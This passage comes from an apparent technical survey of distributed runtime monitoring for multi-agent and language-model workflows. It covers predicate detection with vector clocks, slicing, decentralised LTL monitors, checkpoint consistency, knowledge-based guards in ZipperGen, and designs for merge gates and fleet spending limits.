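Translating satisfiability, another NP-complete problem, into this one shows why it is hard. Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes a logical formula true. In the translation, each variable has its own component, which starts with the value false and has a single event that changes it to true. The components send no messages, so every assignment corresponds to a consistent cut. The formula is then satisfiable exactly when "possibly" holds for it, so a fast check for every condition would also solve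 satisfiability fast.

Even conditions that look simple can be hard. Suppose robots work in pairs, and the danger is that every pair has at least one robot offline:

(R1 offline ∨ R2 offline) ∧ (R3 offline ∨ R4 offline) ∧ ...

*On Detecting Global Predicates in Distributed Computations* shows that the problem remains NP-complete for conditions of this form, even though no robot appears in more than one pair. Without messages, a checker could examine each pair separately, and the problem would be trivial. Messages make it hard because they restrict which states robots in different pairs can be in at the same time.

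These results concern the worst case over all conditions and runs. According to Francalanza and colleagues, the best current methods are more efficient because they accept only certain classes of conditions.

### Conditions that split into local parts

The most useful of these classes is the conjunction of local conditions, each concerning one component. Ψ is an example, because the TestRunner alone determines whether the status is "failed", and whether the Committer holds the pass and has not decided depends only on the Committer. Another example is the condition for Yang and colleagues' leak alarm, that every robot detects a leak.

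Vijay Garg and Brian Waldecker found an efficient algorithm for this class in the 1990s. Each component reports only the states in which its own part of the condition is true, along with their vector clocks. The checker keeps these candidates in one queue per component and uses the clocks to compare the ones at the front. If one component left its candidate state before another entered its own, the checker permanently discards the earlier candidate, because the second component's later states also come too late to overlap with it.

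An invented run with three robots shows the procedure.

| Event | What happens | Vector clock (R1, R2, R3) | Leak detected afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | R1 detects a leak | (1, 0, 0) | yes |
| x2 | R1 stops detecting it and sends R2 a message | (2, 0, 0) | no |
| x3 | R1 detects the leak again | (3, 0, 0) | yes |
| y1 | R2 receives the message | (2, 1, 0) | no |
| y2 | R2 detects a leak | (2, 2, 0) | yes |
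| z1 | R3 detects a leak | (0, 0, 1) | yes |

The queues contain x1 and x3 for R1, y2 for R2, and z1 for R3. The checker starts with x1, y2 and z1. The R1 entry of y2 is 2, so R1 had reached its second event, and stopped detecting the leak, before R2 detected it. The checker discards x1 and moves on to x3, which gives the cut (3, 2, 1). No vector has an entry larger than the number of events the cut includes from that robot, so the cut is consistent and all three robots may have detected the leak at the same time. The checker examined only four candidate events, although the run has 16 consistent cuts.

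For n components with up to m states each, the number of steps grows in proportion to n²m. With ten components and 101 states each, n²m is about 10,000, while the number of cuts is about 10²⁰.

Garg and Waldecker also found an efficient method for "definitely". With two components, it looks for two periods, one for each component, during which that component's part is true. The start of each period must have happened before the end of the other. For Ψ, the TestRunner's period starts at t3 and does not end during the run, while the Committer's period starts at c1 and ends at c2. Since t3 did not happen before c2, "definitely Ψ" fails, which agrees with the search.

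Some useful conditions don't split this way. Ψ, like Φ, also requires the two candidates to match, which means comparing variables of two components. Repeating the check for each candidate avoids this comparison. The first check tests whether the TestRunner has failed A while the Committer is about to merge A, the second does the same for B, and so on. The condition on pairs of robots also splits into conjunctions, one for each way of choosing a robot from every pair. Ten pairs give 1,024 conjunctions, which is manageable, but thirty give about a billion.

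Yang and colleagues give another example of a condition that can't be split into separate checks for each robot: the average temperature is above a threshold. No single robot can tell whether the average is too high. Efficient methods exist for deciding whether a sum can exceed a threshold, but deciding whether it can equal an exact value is hard in general. If each component can add one number to a total, checking for an exact value means deciding whether some subset of the numbers has that sum, which is the NP-complete subset sum problem.

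Chase and Garg generalise the idea behind discarding candidates. They call a condition linear if, for every cut in which it is false, some component must take another step before the condition can become true. If a program can identify that component quickly at each cut, it can start from the empty cut and advance the identified component each time until it reaches the smallest cut that satisfies the condition. Conjunctions of local conditions are linear, but "at least one of two components has finished" is not, because either component could make it true, so there may be no smallest cut.

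### Slicing the run

For a condition outside these classes, a checker can first slice the run to remove parts that cannot affect the result. A slice of a run for a given condition is the smallest set of consistent cuts that contains every cut satisfying the condition and is closed under union and intersection. Francalanza and colleagues note that if the condition was true in some state of the run, it is also true in some state of the slice.

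In the merge example, the slice for Ψ contains only two cuts, (3, 1) and (4, 1), instead of 12. If the full condition also has a part that no efficient algorithm can handle, the checker can slice the run for Ψ and then search only the slice for cuts that satisfy that part.

Slicing can greatly reduce the number of cuts to search. In the earlier example, ten components have 100 events each. If the easy part of the condition is a conjunction and each local part is true in three of its component's 101 states, the slice has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 cuts, which a laptop could search almost instantly.

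Slicing can also fail to rule out any cuts. For example, suppose two components have one event each and exchange no messages, and the condition is that exactly one of them has acted. Two of the four cuts satisfy it. The slice must also include their union, in which both components have acted, and their intersection, in which neither has, so it is the whole run.

### Monitoring temporal formulas

To check requirements about the order of states, such as robots passing the gateway in a fixed sequence, a monitor must search paths as well as cuts. *Monitoring Distributed Component-Based Systems* (Nazarpour, Falcone and colleagues, 2017) presents RVDIST, a tool that checks formulas of linear temporal logic while the system runs. In the systems it monitors, several schedulers coordinate the components' joint actions and send events with vector clocks to a central monitor, which builds the lattice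 as the events arrive.

At each cut, the monitor stores, for every path leading there, the formula that the rest of the run must satisfy. If the formula is Gp, meaning that p must always hold, it remains Gp after a state in which p is true, but becomes "false" after a state in which p is false and stays false on that path whatever happens later.

The worked example has three tanks, all drained at first, and two schedulers. One scheduler fills tanks 1 and 2 together. The other fills tank 3 and later drains tanks 2 and 3. The requirement is that at every moment tank 3 is drained or tank 1 is full. The two filling actions are concurrent, so the monitor considers three paths, one for each order and one in which they happen simultaneously. The requirement fails only if tank 3 fills first. After the last event, one path is left with "false" and the other two with the original formula, so the run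 may have violated the requirement, but this isn't certain.

Events can reach the monitor late. If the draining action arrives before an event it depends on, the monitor queues the action. Nazarpour and colleagues prove that the result is the same no matter how events from different schedulers interleave on arrival.

The monitor saves memory by deleting a cut once the lattice contains another with more events from every scheduler, since no future event can extend the older cut. In experiments on several distributed systems, the size of the stored lattice did not depend on the number of events received, and Nazarpour and colleagues describe the overhead as low. This makes long runs practical, but deletion depends on every scheduler continuing to report. If one scheduler sends no events while another sends 1,000, no stored cut has more events from the first scheduler, so the monitor cannot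 delete anything.

The structure of a condition also affects how hard it is to check whether the condition holds throughout some possible order of events, or throughout all of them. Sen and Garg found polynomial-time algorithms for these checks when the condition is linear. They also considered conditions for which "possibly" and "definitely" always give the same answer. Deciding whether such a condition holds throughout some order is NP-complete.

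### Checkpoints in machine-learning clusters

Chandy and Lamport mention that snapshots can also save a system's state so that it can resume after a failure. Training a large AI model depends on such checkpoints because the model's weights and other training data are spread over thousands of processors, and interruptions are frequent. Borrill's preprint *Why Atomicity Matters to AI/ML Infrastructure* (2026) cites Meta's count of 419 interruptions in 54 days while it trained Llama 3 on 16,384 processors.

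Borrill argues that engineers treat a checkpoint as if everything were saved at one instant, when no such instant exists. If some machines restart from the new state and others from the old one, training can continue without an error message. In his example, the weights come from the latest step, but the running average of past gradients, which the training algorithm uses to adjust the weights, is one step old. He calculates that, with the usual setting, the next average is off by 9% of the previous gradient. His formula leaves out a term, and the error is actually 9% of the difference between that gradient and the old average. The error in the average shrinks by a tenth at each later step, but its effect on the weights can remain.

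The main theorem is that no checkpoint protocol can choose a clock time for each checkpoint and guarantee that, at that time, either all components have durably saved the new state or all still have only older ones. It assumes at least two components, no limit on delays, and components that may crash while saving and recover later. For any chosen time, the proof constructs a run in which one component has finished saving by then and another is halfway through and then crashes.

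In the theorem, the time for each checkpoint is set before anyone knows how the run will go. With unlimited delays, no such time could guarantee that saving had finished. The crash is hardly needed, since the components already disagree when it happens. Read literally, the theorem also has an exception, because all components have only the old state at any time before saving begins. In a run where every component succeeds, they all have the new state once the last one finishes, but nobody can know in advance when that will be.

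The theorem therefore rules out relying on the clock, for example by assuming that the noon checkpoint must be complete by five past twelve, but it does not rule out reliable checkpoints. Borrill proposes a protocol for them, which he acknowledges is a form of two-phase commit, a standard database technique. Each component saves the new state, keeps the old one and reports that it is ready. If all the reports arrive in time, a coordinator declares the checkpoint valid. Otherwise, it tells the components to discard the new state. After a crash, the components use the new state only if the coordinator declared it valid. The weakness of two-phase commit is that if the coordinator crashes, components that have reported ready may have to wait for it to recover.

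Borrill also says that the Chandy–Lamport algorithm does not help, because training networks can reorder messages and components can fail. This is true of the original algorithm, but numbering the messages solves the reordering problem, and after a crash a system can discard any incomplete snapshot and return to the last complete one. Markers ensure that the recorded states are consistent with each other, while two-phase commit ensures that the system uses either all of them or none. If every processor saves its state at the end of the same numbered training step, with no messages in transit, the step number already identifies a consistent set of states. Agents that work at their own pace have no common step number, so a system that restores them after a crash needs both markers and two-phase commit.

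Borrill's probabilities need a similar qualification. He assumes that a checkpoint has n parts, each saved independently with probability q of success. The chance that all succeed or all fail is qⁿ + (1 − q)ⁿ. For 4,000 parts and q = 0.9999, this is about 0.67, so about two attempts in three succeed, although Borrill concludes that incomplete checkpoints are the expected outcome at scale. If a coordinator rejects incomplete attempts, the system needs about 1.5 attempts per valid checkpoint. At q = 0.999, it would need about 55. Unreliable storage can therefore make checkpointing impractical without making it unsafe.

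For a given q, matters improve when failures tend to occur together, though he says they get worse. If all 4,000 parts depended on one power supply and failed only when it did, they would all succeed with probability 0.9999, and old and new states would never be mixed.

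## Checking a run from each component's local state

Collecting a snapshot takes a round of messages, and the Committer needs an answer at c2, before it merges. It can evaluate its guard in time because the guard refers only to the causal past of the decision. But part of that past is the TestRunner's history, which is on another machine. Sen and colleagues designed a monitor for such formulas that sends no messages of its own. Each component keeps a table about the others, called a knowledge vector, and attaches it to the messages it already sends. ZipperGen uses a version of this monitor that Bollig adapted to agent workflows.

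### What each component stores and sends

Before the run, the framework lists every guard in the workflow with all its subformulas, and every component gets the same list. During the run, each component keeps:

- a vector clock
- its own variables
- a table of truth values with a row for each component and a column for each subformula, in which the row for component B holds the values at B's latest visible event
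- a table of variable values, limited to variables that some formula reads from another component, such as the candidate's identifier

The TestRunner evaluates its own history at each of its events. The Committer reads the result from its copy of the TestRunner's row, so it never has to evaluate that history itself.

At every event, a component takes these steps:

1. If the event is a receipt, it compares the clock in the message with its own. Wherever the message has a higher count for some component, it copies that component's rows from the message. Then it takes the larger count in each position.
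2. It sets aside the truth values in its own row, which describe its previous event.
3. It adds 1 to its own count and updates its variables.
4. It evaluates every subformula, starting with the simplest, and writes the results into its own row.
5. If the event is a send, it attaches the clock and both tables to the message.

The truth of a formula with "since" depends on the whole history, but the component only needs to store the formula's truth value at the previous event. φ1 S φ2 is true now if φ2 is true now, or if φ1 is true now and φ1 S φ2 was true at the previous event.

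Let V stand for (status ≠ failed) S (status = passed), the core of the merge guard. When the status changes to "checking", V keeps the value it had one event earlier, so it stays true if the status was "passed" and false if it was "failed".

The values saved in step 2 also prevent new information from changing earlier results. At c3, the Committer evaluates Y @TestRunner(status = passed) as true because it uses the value it recorded at c2. Recomputing that value from the row it had just received would give false.

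Formulas can also refer to what information had reached another component. With @TestRunner(@Committer(merged)), the Committer can check whether news of the merge had reached the TestRunner by the latest TestRunner event visible to the Committer. The Committer has to read this value from the TestRunner's row, because its own variable became true as soon as it merged.

### The guard on the merge example

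The running example has one candidate and no Security agent, so the guard reduces to @TestRunner(V).

| Event | Vector clock (T, C) | What the component does | V at the latest visible TestRunner event |
|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | (1, 0) | Status is "passed", so V becomes true | true |
| t2 | (2, 0) | Sends the pass with the clock and V = true | true |
| t3 | (3, 0) | Status is "failed", so V becomes false | false |
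| t4 | (4, 0) | Sends the failure with the clock and V = false | false |
| c1 | (2, 1) | Copies the TestRunner's row, because 2 is larger than 0 | true |
| c2 | (2, 2) | Evaluates the guard and merges | true |
| c3 | (4, 3) | Copies the TestRunner's row, because 4 is larger than 2 | false |

At c2 the latest visible TestRunner event is t2, so the guard holds and the merge proceeds. At c3 the guard no longer holds. ZipperGen computes this new value but acts on guards only at branches, so the change has no effect unless the workflow branches again after c3.

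### Reports that arrive out of order

Suppose the network delays the pass until after the failure report has arrived. On receiving the failure report, the Committer copies the TestRunner's row with V = false and sets its clock to (4, 1). When the pass arrives with the clock (2, 0), its count for the TestRunner is 2, which is lower than the Committer's 4, so the Committer copies nothing and the guard stays false.

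The late pass still updates the Committer's own variables. If the Committer stores each incoming result in a variable called `report`, that variable now contains "passed", and a guard that tested it would allow the merge. The protection applies only to guards that read the TestRunner's row.

The comparison is separate for each component, so it also works when information arrives by several routes. Suppose a message from the Orchestrator reflects four TestRunner events and one Security event, while a message from the Security agent reflects two TestRunner events and three Security events. Neither message is more recent overall. Whichever arrives first, the Committer ends up with the TestRunner row from the Orchestrator and the Security row from the Security agent.

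### Why the computed values are correct

Bollig proves that after every event, the value a component computes for a formula is true exactly when the formula holds at that event under the logic's definition. The proof goes through the events in any order compatible with happened-before and shows that after each one, every clock entry still equals the number of its component's events in the causal past, and every row still describes the last of those events.

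A local event or a send adds only itself to the causal past, but a receipt also adds the causal past of the send. Suppose the Committer receives a message from the Orchestrator. Any Security event now visible to the Committer was either already visible to it or visible to the Orchestrator when it sent the message. Both sets are initial stretches of Security's sequence of events, so their union is the longer of the two. The larger count is therefore correct, and so is the row that comes with it.

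The Orchestrator cannot have more recent information about the Committer than the Committer itself has, because that information would have to come from an event that has not happened yet. Once the rows are correct, we can work out the formulas' values, starting from the simplest subformulas.

The theorem assumes that every receipt gets the tables attached to the matching send, and that each component keeps its tables between events. A component that restarts with empty tables violates the second assumption. The theorem also takes the recorded events and links as given. If the Committer reads a results file through a channel outside the framework, the record will lack that link, and the monitor's answer will be correct for the record but may be wrong for the actual run.

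The proof assistant Lean has checked the theorem, the definitions of the logic and of message sequence charts, and the update steps. The Lean version represents tables as mathematical functions and truth values as logical propositions, so the check does not cover finite tables, an executable evaluator, the memory bounds or ZipperGen's Python code. AI coding agents helped with the formalisation, but this is of little concern for the proof itself because Lean checks every step and Bollig reports no skipped steps or added axioms. Someone still has to confirm that the definitions have the intended meaning.

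### What the monitor costs

The monitor takes from 0.047 ms for a local event to 0.072 ms for a receipt when checking the merge guard. Bollig also varied the number of components, basic conditions (such as status = passed) and variables read from other components.

| Components | Basic conditions | Variables | Time per receipt | Data per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (merge guard) | 7 | 1 | 0.072 ms | 1.2 KB |
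| 2 | 16 | 4 | 0.154 ms | 1.1 KB |
| 32 | 16 | 4 | 0.557 ms | 17.0 KB |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 0.102 ms | 1.9 KB |
| 8 | 64 | 4 | 0.764 ms | 14.1 KB |
| 8 | 128 | 128 | 2.903 ms | 58.0 KB |

In the receipt tests, each message replaced the rows of every other component, so an ordinary message, which replaces fewer, should take less time.

Message size grows roughly in proportion to the number of components, by about 0.5 KB per component in the tests with 16 conditions. At that rate, a system of 1,200 agents would attach over 600 KB to every message. Much of this size comes from the encoding. The merge guard has 16 subformulas, so four components need 64 truth values, which would fit in eight bytes, but Bollig's prototype writes them as JSON text, along with four counters and four candidate identifiers. A compact encoding would save a lot of space, and so would keeping clock entries only for the components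 that the formulas mention, as Sen and colleagues do.

### Guards written by a coding agent

A correct monitor can still evaluate the wrong formula, as the misplaced "since" in one of the three runs of Bollig's coding-agent test showed. Each run started from a fresh project, with a guide that showed how to read another component's variable but gave no example of a temporal operator. In the two runs without the mistake, the agent looked up the documentation of "since". In the other, it first guessed the name Since, and ZipperGen's validation rejected the capital letter and suggested the correct spelling. Validation did not catch the misplacement because the formula was well formed, so the agent had to rely on its own tests to find it. Three runs are too few to estimate an error rate.

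A simpler task required no temporal operator. One component stored the outcome of a coin toss, and a meaningless token travelled from it through two others to a fourth, which had to report the outcome. All three runs produced a correct guard. No agent put the outcome in a message, but it reached the last component through the monitor's tables. A designer who wants to keep a variable private should therefore not use it in a guard that another component evaluates.

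### Splitting a protocol among local monitors

The merge guard checks a condition for one component's decision. Other requirements concern a whole conversation, such as who may send what to whom and in what order. In *Decentralizing MAS Monitoring with DecAMon*, Ferrando, Ancona and Mascardi (2017) start from a protocol for all the agents and work out which agents can have separate monitors.

A protocol can be written as a trace expression, which combines events by sequence, choice and shuffling (any interleaving). In decentralised monitoring, each monitor checks only the part of the protocol that involves its own agents. In one example, either Alice asks Dave for a meeting or Carol asks Bob for one, but not both. If both messages are sent, the run violates the protocol, but four separate monitors, one per agent, would each observe only permitted behaviour.

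The DecAMon algorithm finds pairs of events like these, called critical points. In each pair, the events are alternatives in the protocol or one comes directly after the other, but no agent takes part in both. An agent from one event must share a monitor with an agent from the other. For the meeting protocol, it is enough to group Alice with Carol, Alice with Bob, Dave with Carol, or Dave with Bob. Ferrando and colleagues prove that with such a grouping, the local monitors together detect a violation at a critical point exactly when a single central monitor would.

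Applying the method to the merge example shows why the race is hard to check locally. Suppose the protocol allows either a failure or a merge for each candidate, but not both. The failure at t3 involves only the TestRunner and the merge decision at c2 involves only the Committer, so the two components must share a monitor. Since they are the only components, the shared monitor is again a central one.

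Larger protocols offer more safe groupings to choose from. For one with 15 agents and nine messages, DecAMon found 5,632 in about two minutes, the first of them in 9 ms. Three of the eleven test protocols needed no grouping.

These examples treat sending and receiving a message as one event that involves both agents. If they are separate events, each involves only one agent, and the sender and receiver can have to share a monitor because the receiver's monitor alone cannot check whether the message was sent. In a short protocol where one agent messages two others in turn, all three end up sharing one monitor. Ferrando and colleagues note that a designer can relax this requirement if the network guarantees that every received message has a genuine sender.

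Their theorem also assumes that a group's monitor receives the group's events in the right order. Order matters when the events must happen in sequence, but not when they are alternatives, because then the protocol is broken as soon as both have happened. If the grouped agents run on different machines, a monitor checking a sequence has the same ordering problem as any log collector and would need vector clocks or something similar.

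### Linear temporal logic with a shared clock

Local monitors can also check formulas of linear temporal logic (LTL), which describe one sequence of global states. Most of this work assumes a shared clock. Francalanza and colleagues use the word "decentralised" for systems with a shared clock, although Sen and colleagues use it in their title for a monitor that does not need one.

In the strictest version, all components observe and communicate in step. Bauer and Falcone (2012), in *Decentralised LTL Monitoring*, defend this assumption by pointing to FlexRay, a communication system for safety-critical parts of cars. If all monitors agree on which step is number 12, they can exchange partly evaluated formulas about that step and know which global state the formulas refer to. El-Hokayem and Falcone (2018), in *On the Monitoring of Decentralized Specifications*, instead track the execution of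 an automaton in a data structure of predictable size, and let designers write separate specifications for different parts of the system.

Language-model agents are not synchronized. *Decentralized Runtime Verification for LTL Properties Using Global Clock* (Dorosty, Faghih and Khamespanah, 2019) lets components change state at any time and messages take any finite time to arrive, but it assumes that all monitors read the same clock. Its method turns the LTL formula into an automaton whose transitions depend on conjunctions of local conditions. Each component records the time intervals in which its own conditions hold. The monitors pass these intervals to one another and intersect them to find which transition became possible first.

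The condition Ψ from the previous section holds when the test has failed while the Committer holds the pass and has not decided. If the clocks agree, the TestRunner's part of Ψ holds from 10.00 and the Committer's part from 9.40 to 10.30. Both hold from 10.00 to 10.30, so the run certainly passed through Ψ. Without clocks, the search of consistent cuts could only return "unknown". But if the Committer's clock is 0.35 seconds ahead, that verdict is wrong, because the Committer's part ended at 9.95 on the TestRunner's clock, before the TestRunner's part began.

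A shared clock also doesn't make information travel faster. If the TestRunner sent its interval at 10.00 and the message took 0.65 seconds, as the failure report did, it would arrive at 10.65, after the merge. Dorosty and colleagues prove that their monitors report every violation and raise no false alarms if no messages are lost, but a report can still arrive too late to prevent the merge.

Their monitors usually need fewer messages than a central one that hears about every change of state. In simulations with drones, the saving depended mainly on the formula:

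| Requirement for a leader and ten followers | Central monitor's messages relative to the local monitors', average | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| At some point all are at the destination | 31.5 times as many | 8.4 and 60.6 |
| The leader arrives and stays until all followers are there | 2.2 times as many | 0.48 and 16.8 |

The monitors watch only one transition for the requirement in the first row, but many at once for the one in the second. In the worst case for the second requirement, the local monitors sent about twice as many messages as the central one. The counts do not include message size.

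*Decentralized Stream Runtime Verification for Timed Asynchronous Networks* (Danielsson and Sánchez, 2023) allows clocks that differ slightly. The monitors work in numbered rounds lasting seconds or tens of seconds, so a difference of milliseconds does not matter. They can compute the result for a round however late its data arrives. In the paper's fire alarm example, each room's monitor computes how much the temperature and carbon dioxide have risen, and a central monitor compares the results with thresholds. This method suits conditions that change slowly. Ψ lasted only 0.3 seconds, so sampling once a second would have had about a 30% chance of detecting it.

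Without a shared clock, the events an LTL monitor checks may have happened in any of several orders. Dorosty and colleagues note that an earlier algorithm designed for this case by Mostafa and Bonakdarpour can report only possible violations and possible satisfactions. Chai and Schlingloff (2014) use five truth values to handle uncertainty about both the order of unrelated events and what will happen next.

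### Whether the merge was correct

The knowledge-vector monitor is exact about the causal past but gives no information about concurrent events, and a different CPL formula would not help. If the further tests had never found a fault, the causal past of the merge decision would still consist of t1, t2, c1 and c2, with the same values, so every CPL formula would have the same truth value at c2 as in the actual run. A guard that blocked the merge in the actual run would therefore also have blocked it if the tests had found no fault.

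The best argument for calling the merge correct is that the Committer could not have told the good case from the bad one using the information it had. The decision is also easy to audit, because anyone with the Committer's causal past can recompute the guard and get the same answer, even if the clocks were wrong.

However, the main branch now contains a faulty program, and the guard sets no limit on how old a pass may be. If the TestRunner lost its network connection just after t2, the guard would stay true for hours, no matter how many failures the TestRunner recorded. Slower communication makes the guard easier to satisfy, which is a serious weakness in a safety requirement.

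So the Committer acted correctly, but its guard alone does not protect the main branch. The Committer could ask the TestRunner for its status before each merge and wait for the reply. Because the TestRunner replies after it is asked, the status is no older than the time since the question, which the Committer can measure on its own clock. In the example, if the clocks agree, a question sent at 10.30 would reveal the failure and prevent the merge. A fault could still occur after the reply, but a disconnected TestRunner would now block merges instead of allowing them. The workflow could also include a second decision after c3, where the Committer reverts the merge if the guard has become false.

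## Choosing between snapshots and local state

The Committer's guard was true at c2, but the patch it merged may already have failed. Whether a better guard could have prevented this depends on what the Committer could have known at c2. Distributed computing theory has an exact definition of this kind of knowledge.

### What it means for a component to know a fact

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) defines knowledge by comparing all the runs a system could have. Let rᵢ(t) be the local state of component i at time t in run r. Then i knows φ at time t in run r, written Kᵢφ, if φ is true at every time t′ in every possible run r′ for which r′ᵢ(t′) = rᵢ(t). In other words, φ holds at every point that i cannot distinguish from the current one. The current point is one of these, so a component can only know true facts, though it can believe false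 ones.

A component can know something in this sense without thinking, as *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (Moses, 2016) shows with a lamp switch. When the switch is off, it "knows" that the lamp is dark, because no possible run has the switch off and the lamp lit. If the bulb can burn out, the switch does not know that the lamp is lit when it is on. Moses recommends including in a component's local state whatever the component can use to make decisions. For a language-model agent, that is the prompt, so a failure report that has dropped out of the prompt is no longer part of the agent's local state.

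At c2 the Committer knows that the TestRunner's status was "passed" at t2, since no possible run contains a report of a pass without a pass. It does not know whether the status is still "passed", because its local state is the same whether or not the TestRunner has found a fault since then. Under the revised protocol, a Committer that has received a final pass does know the current status, because no possible run has a failure after a final pass.

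### Acting on a condition requires knowing it

Moses proves a principle he calls knowledge of preconditions. If a component may perform an action only when ψ is true, then it may perform the action only when it knows ψ.

To prove this, suppose the Committer merges without knowing that the status is not "failed". By the definition of knowledge, there is another possible run in which the Committer has the same local state and the status is "failed". The Committer acts on its local state, so it merges in that run too and breaks the rule.

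Moses assumes that a component's local state completely determines whether it acts. As he notes, the theorem as stated therefore does not cover asynchronous systems, where a component may pause for any length of time before acting. An agent that samples its answers from a language model does not fit the assumption either. But a safety rule has to hold in every possible run, so a single run in which the Committer could merge a failing patch breaks it. For such a rule, it is therefore enough that whatever a component can do in one run, it can also do in any run that looks the same to it. *How processes learn* (Chandy and Misra, 1985) uses a model in which this is true of sends and local actions.

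Moses gives the example of a cash machine that may pay only customers with enough money in their accounts. When the machine loses its connection to the bank, it turns away Alice, who has plenty. The bank's rule doesn't explicitly require the machine to know the balance, but a machine that paid without knowing it would eventually pay someone without enough money.

The principle also explains why rewriting the merge guard would not have helped, since the TestRunner could still withdraw the pass.

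### How knowledge spreads

Without clocks, a component can learn about a change in another component's state only through a chain of messages. Chandy and Misra prove this for nested knowledge as well. For example, the Committer can know that the Orchestrator knows that the TestRunner has finished only after a chain of messages has run from the TestRunner to the Orchestrator and then to the Committer.

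They also prove that if the Committer knows the status is "passed", the status cannot change until a chain of messages from the Committer has reached the TestRunner. Otherwise the Committer would still "know" something false, which the definition of knowledge rules out. So a component can change its status freely only while the others are unsure of it, and no component can always know another's changing status.

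Some tasks need common knowledge, a stronger form of group knowledge. Halpern and Moses write Eφ for "everyone in the group knows φ", E²φ for "everyone knows that everyone knows φ", and so on. The fact φ is common knowledge if Eᵏφ holds for every k. Moses shows that components need common knowledge to act simultaneously. If two robots may let go of a shared load only at the same instant, each precondition for letting go must be common knowledge between them.

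Messages that may get lost cannot produce common knowledge. In the coordinated attack problem, the standard illustration, two generals must attack together but can communicate only by a messenger whom the enemy may capture. Each delivered message adds at most one level of knowledge. Suppose k is the smallest number of delivered messages after which some plan succeeds. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so the other general must attack even if it did not. The last message was therefore unnecessary, which contradicts the choice of k. So if the generals never attack without communicating, they never attack at all. More generally, Halpern and Moses prove that when delivery is not guaranteed, a fact can become common knowledge only if it would have done so with no messages delivered.

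Guaranteed message delivery doesn't let components gain common knowledge if delays have no limit. When a fact is common knowledge, every component knows that it is, so each component's own state determines whether it is. But each event changes the state of only one component. An event at the TestRunner leaves the Committer's state unchanged, so it cannot change whether the fact is common knowledge. Neither can an event at the Committer, because it leaves the TestRunner's state unchanged. Chandy and Misra conclude that components in such a system never gain or lose common knowledge.

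Ben-Zvi and Moses (2013) note in *The Shape of Reactive Coordination Tasks* that clocks and limits on message delay often make common knowledge attainable. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) redefines the term so that it applies in changing situations where traditional common knowledge does not arise. A designer without clocks can often avoid the need for common knowledge by requiring events to happen in a set order instead of simultaneously. For example, the designer can enforce "release only after sign-off" with one chain of messages, but cannot make all components switch to the new version at the same instant.

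### Justified mistakes

A local guard uses only what one component knows, whereas a snapshot combines what several components know. Halpern and Moses say that a group has distributed knowledge of a fact if someone who knew everything its members know would know the fact. When a detection algorithm finds a deadlock, one component learns a fact that was previously distributed knowledge. Collecting a snapshot likewise lets one component learn whatever the recorded states together imply.

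After t3 and c2, the TestRunner and the Committer have distributed knowledge that a patch has failed and that someone has merged it, but not of whether the failure or the merge came first. This is why the search of global states returned "unknown". Checking the Committer's local state gives a definite answer to a different question, whether the merge was justified.

The main branch's maintainer can correctly object that the rule was about the code, so a justified mistake still breaks it. By knowledge of preconditions, the Committer has to know that the condition holds in order to satisfy a rule about the world. If another component can change the condition, there are only three ways to ensure that the Committer knows it holds.

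It can wait for a fact that never changes, such as the final pass. In the earlier example, this increases the wait for a good patch from 5 minutes to 45. It also means refusing legitimate actions whenever word of that fact fails to arrive, as happened to Alice at the cash machine.

The Committer can lock the condition, so that the TestRunner may not change its status until the Committer releases the lock. Each merge then needs a request and a reply first, and the TestRunner has to hold back its results until the release. If the Committer fails before releasing the lock, the TestRunner stays blocked. The lock also freezes only the recorded status, so the code can be faulty while the TestRunner waits to report the fault. Locks work much better for things a component controls, such as an account balance, than for things it discovers, such as a fault in the code.

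When many components compete for locks, something has to order their requests. According to *Light Cone Consistency* (Landers and Kramer, 2026), a single order that agrees with real time requires two systems, one that stores the data and one that orders all operations and routes every client through itself. The ordering system can become a bottleneck. If the network splits, components that cannot reach it must either stop or give up the common order.

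Finally, the component that needs to act can obtain a promise from another component. Ben-Zvi (2011) points out in *Causality, Knowledge and Coordination in Distributed Systems* that a component needs no message to know a fact that the protocol keeps fixed. If the other component gives up an option in advance, the acting component can rely on that without asking. This reduces flexibility, since whatever the promise sets aside may go unused. A promise that expires after ten minutes would reduce that loss, but it works only if both components can measure the ten minutes.

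### Five questions before choosing

The choice between the methods, and how strict a guard has to be, comes down to five questions about the requirement.

1. Does the verdict have to come before an act that nobody can undo? If so, the component needs a local check, and if the rule allows no exceptions, it must wait, lock or have a promise. If people can undo the act, the component can go by its latest information and correct mistakes later.
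2. Is the property stable? One snapshot is enough to detect a stable property, and a guard can rely on old news of one. For an unstable property, a checker needs the components' full logs, and a guard that merely sees a favourable report doesn't know that it still holds.
3. Is the requirement about order or simultaneity? A message chain can enforce an order. Whether two conditions overlapped in time is a question about global states, and without clocks the answer may be "unknown".
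4. Who may see the data? A snapshot gives one collector every recorded state. Bollig's monitor reveals only the values that guards use, but it passes them to every component that later messages reach. If two companies may not share data, each can evaluate its own part of a condition and report only when that part was true, with vector clocks.
5. How long can the decision wait? A local guard takes a fraction of a millisecond and a question to another component takes one round trip. A snapshot needs markers on every channel and then a search, and a permanent fact may never arrive.

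### A merge gate

The strict rule should apply to the release, because people can revert a merge but can't take back a program once customers have installed it. The Committer can merge under Bollig's guard after 5 minutes, while the release waits until the TestRunner has given that exact version a final pass. Developers then work with recent code that may turn out to be faulty, but customers don't receive any version that has failed its tests.

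This division fails if every merge triggers an automatic release. Merging is then irreversible, so the Committer itself has to wait for the final pass before merging.

The requirement is only that the final pass comes before the release, so a message from the TestRunner to whoever releases the program is sufficient. When the evidence is missing, the Committer can block the merge or, as Bollig suggests, ask a human reviewer. The reviewer improves the decision only by learning something that isn't in the reports the Committer already has, for example by checking the TestRunner directly.

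### A fleet-wide spending limit

Suppose ten purchasing agents may together spend at most $1,000 on a project, and nobody can reverse a payment. "The agents have overspent" is a stable property, so a snapshot will detect it, but only after they have spent the money. To prevent overspending, an agent has to know before each payment that the new total will stay within the limit. That condition is unstable because the other nine can spend at any moment.

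| Design | What the agent checks before paying | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Latest visible totals | The spending it has heard about | The fleet can exceed the limit |
| Central ledger | The ledger's reply to its request | A round trip per payment, and no payments while the ledger is unreachable |
| Separate allowances | Its own remaining allowance | Unused money in the wrong place |

The first design can far exceed the $1,000 limit. If all ten agents have counted $950 in spending and each pays $50 at the same time, the total is $1,450. If no reports get through from the start, each agent counts only its own payments and could spend the full $1,000, for a total of $10,000.

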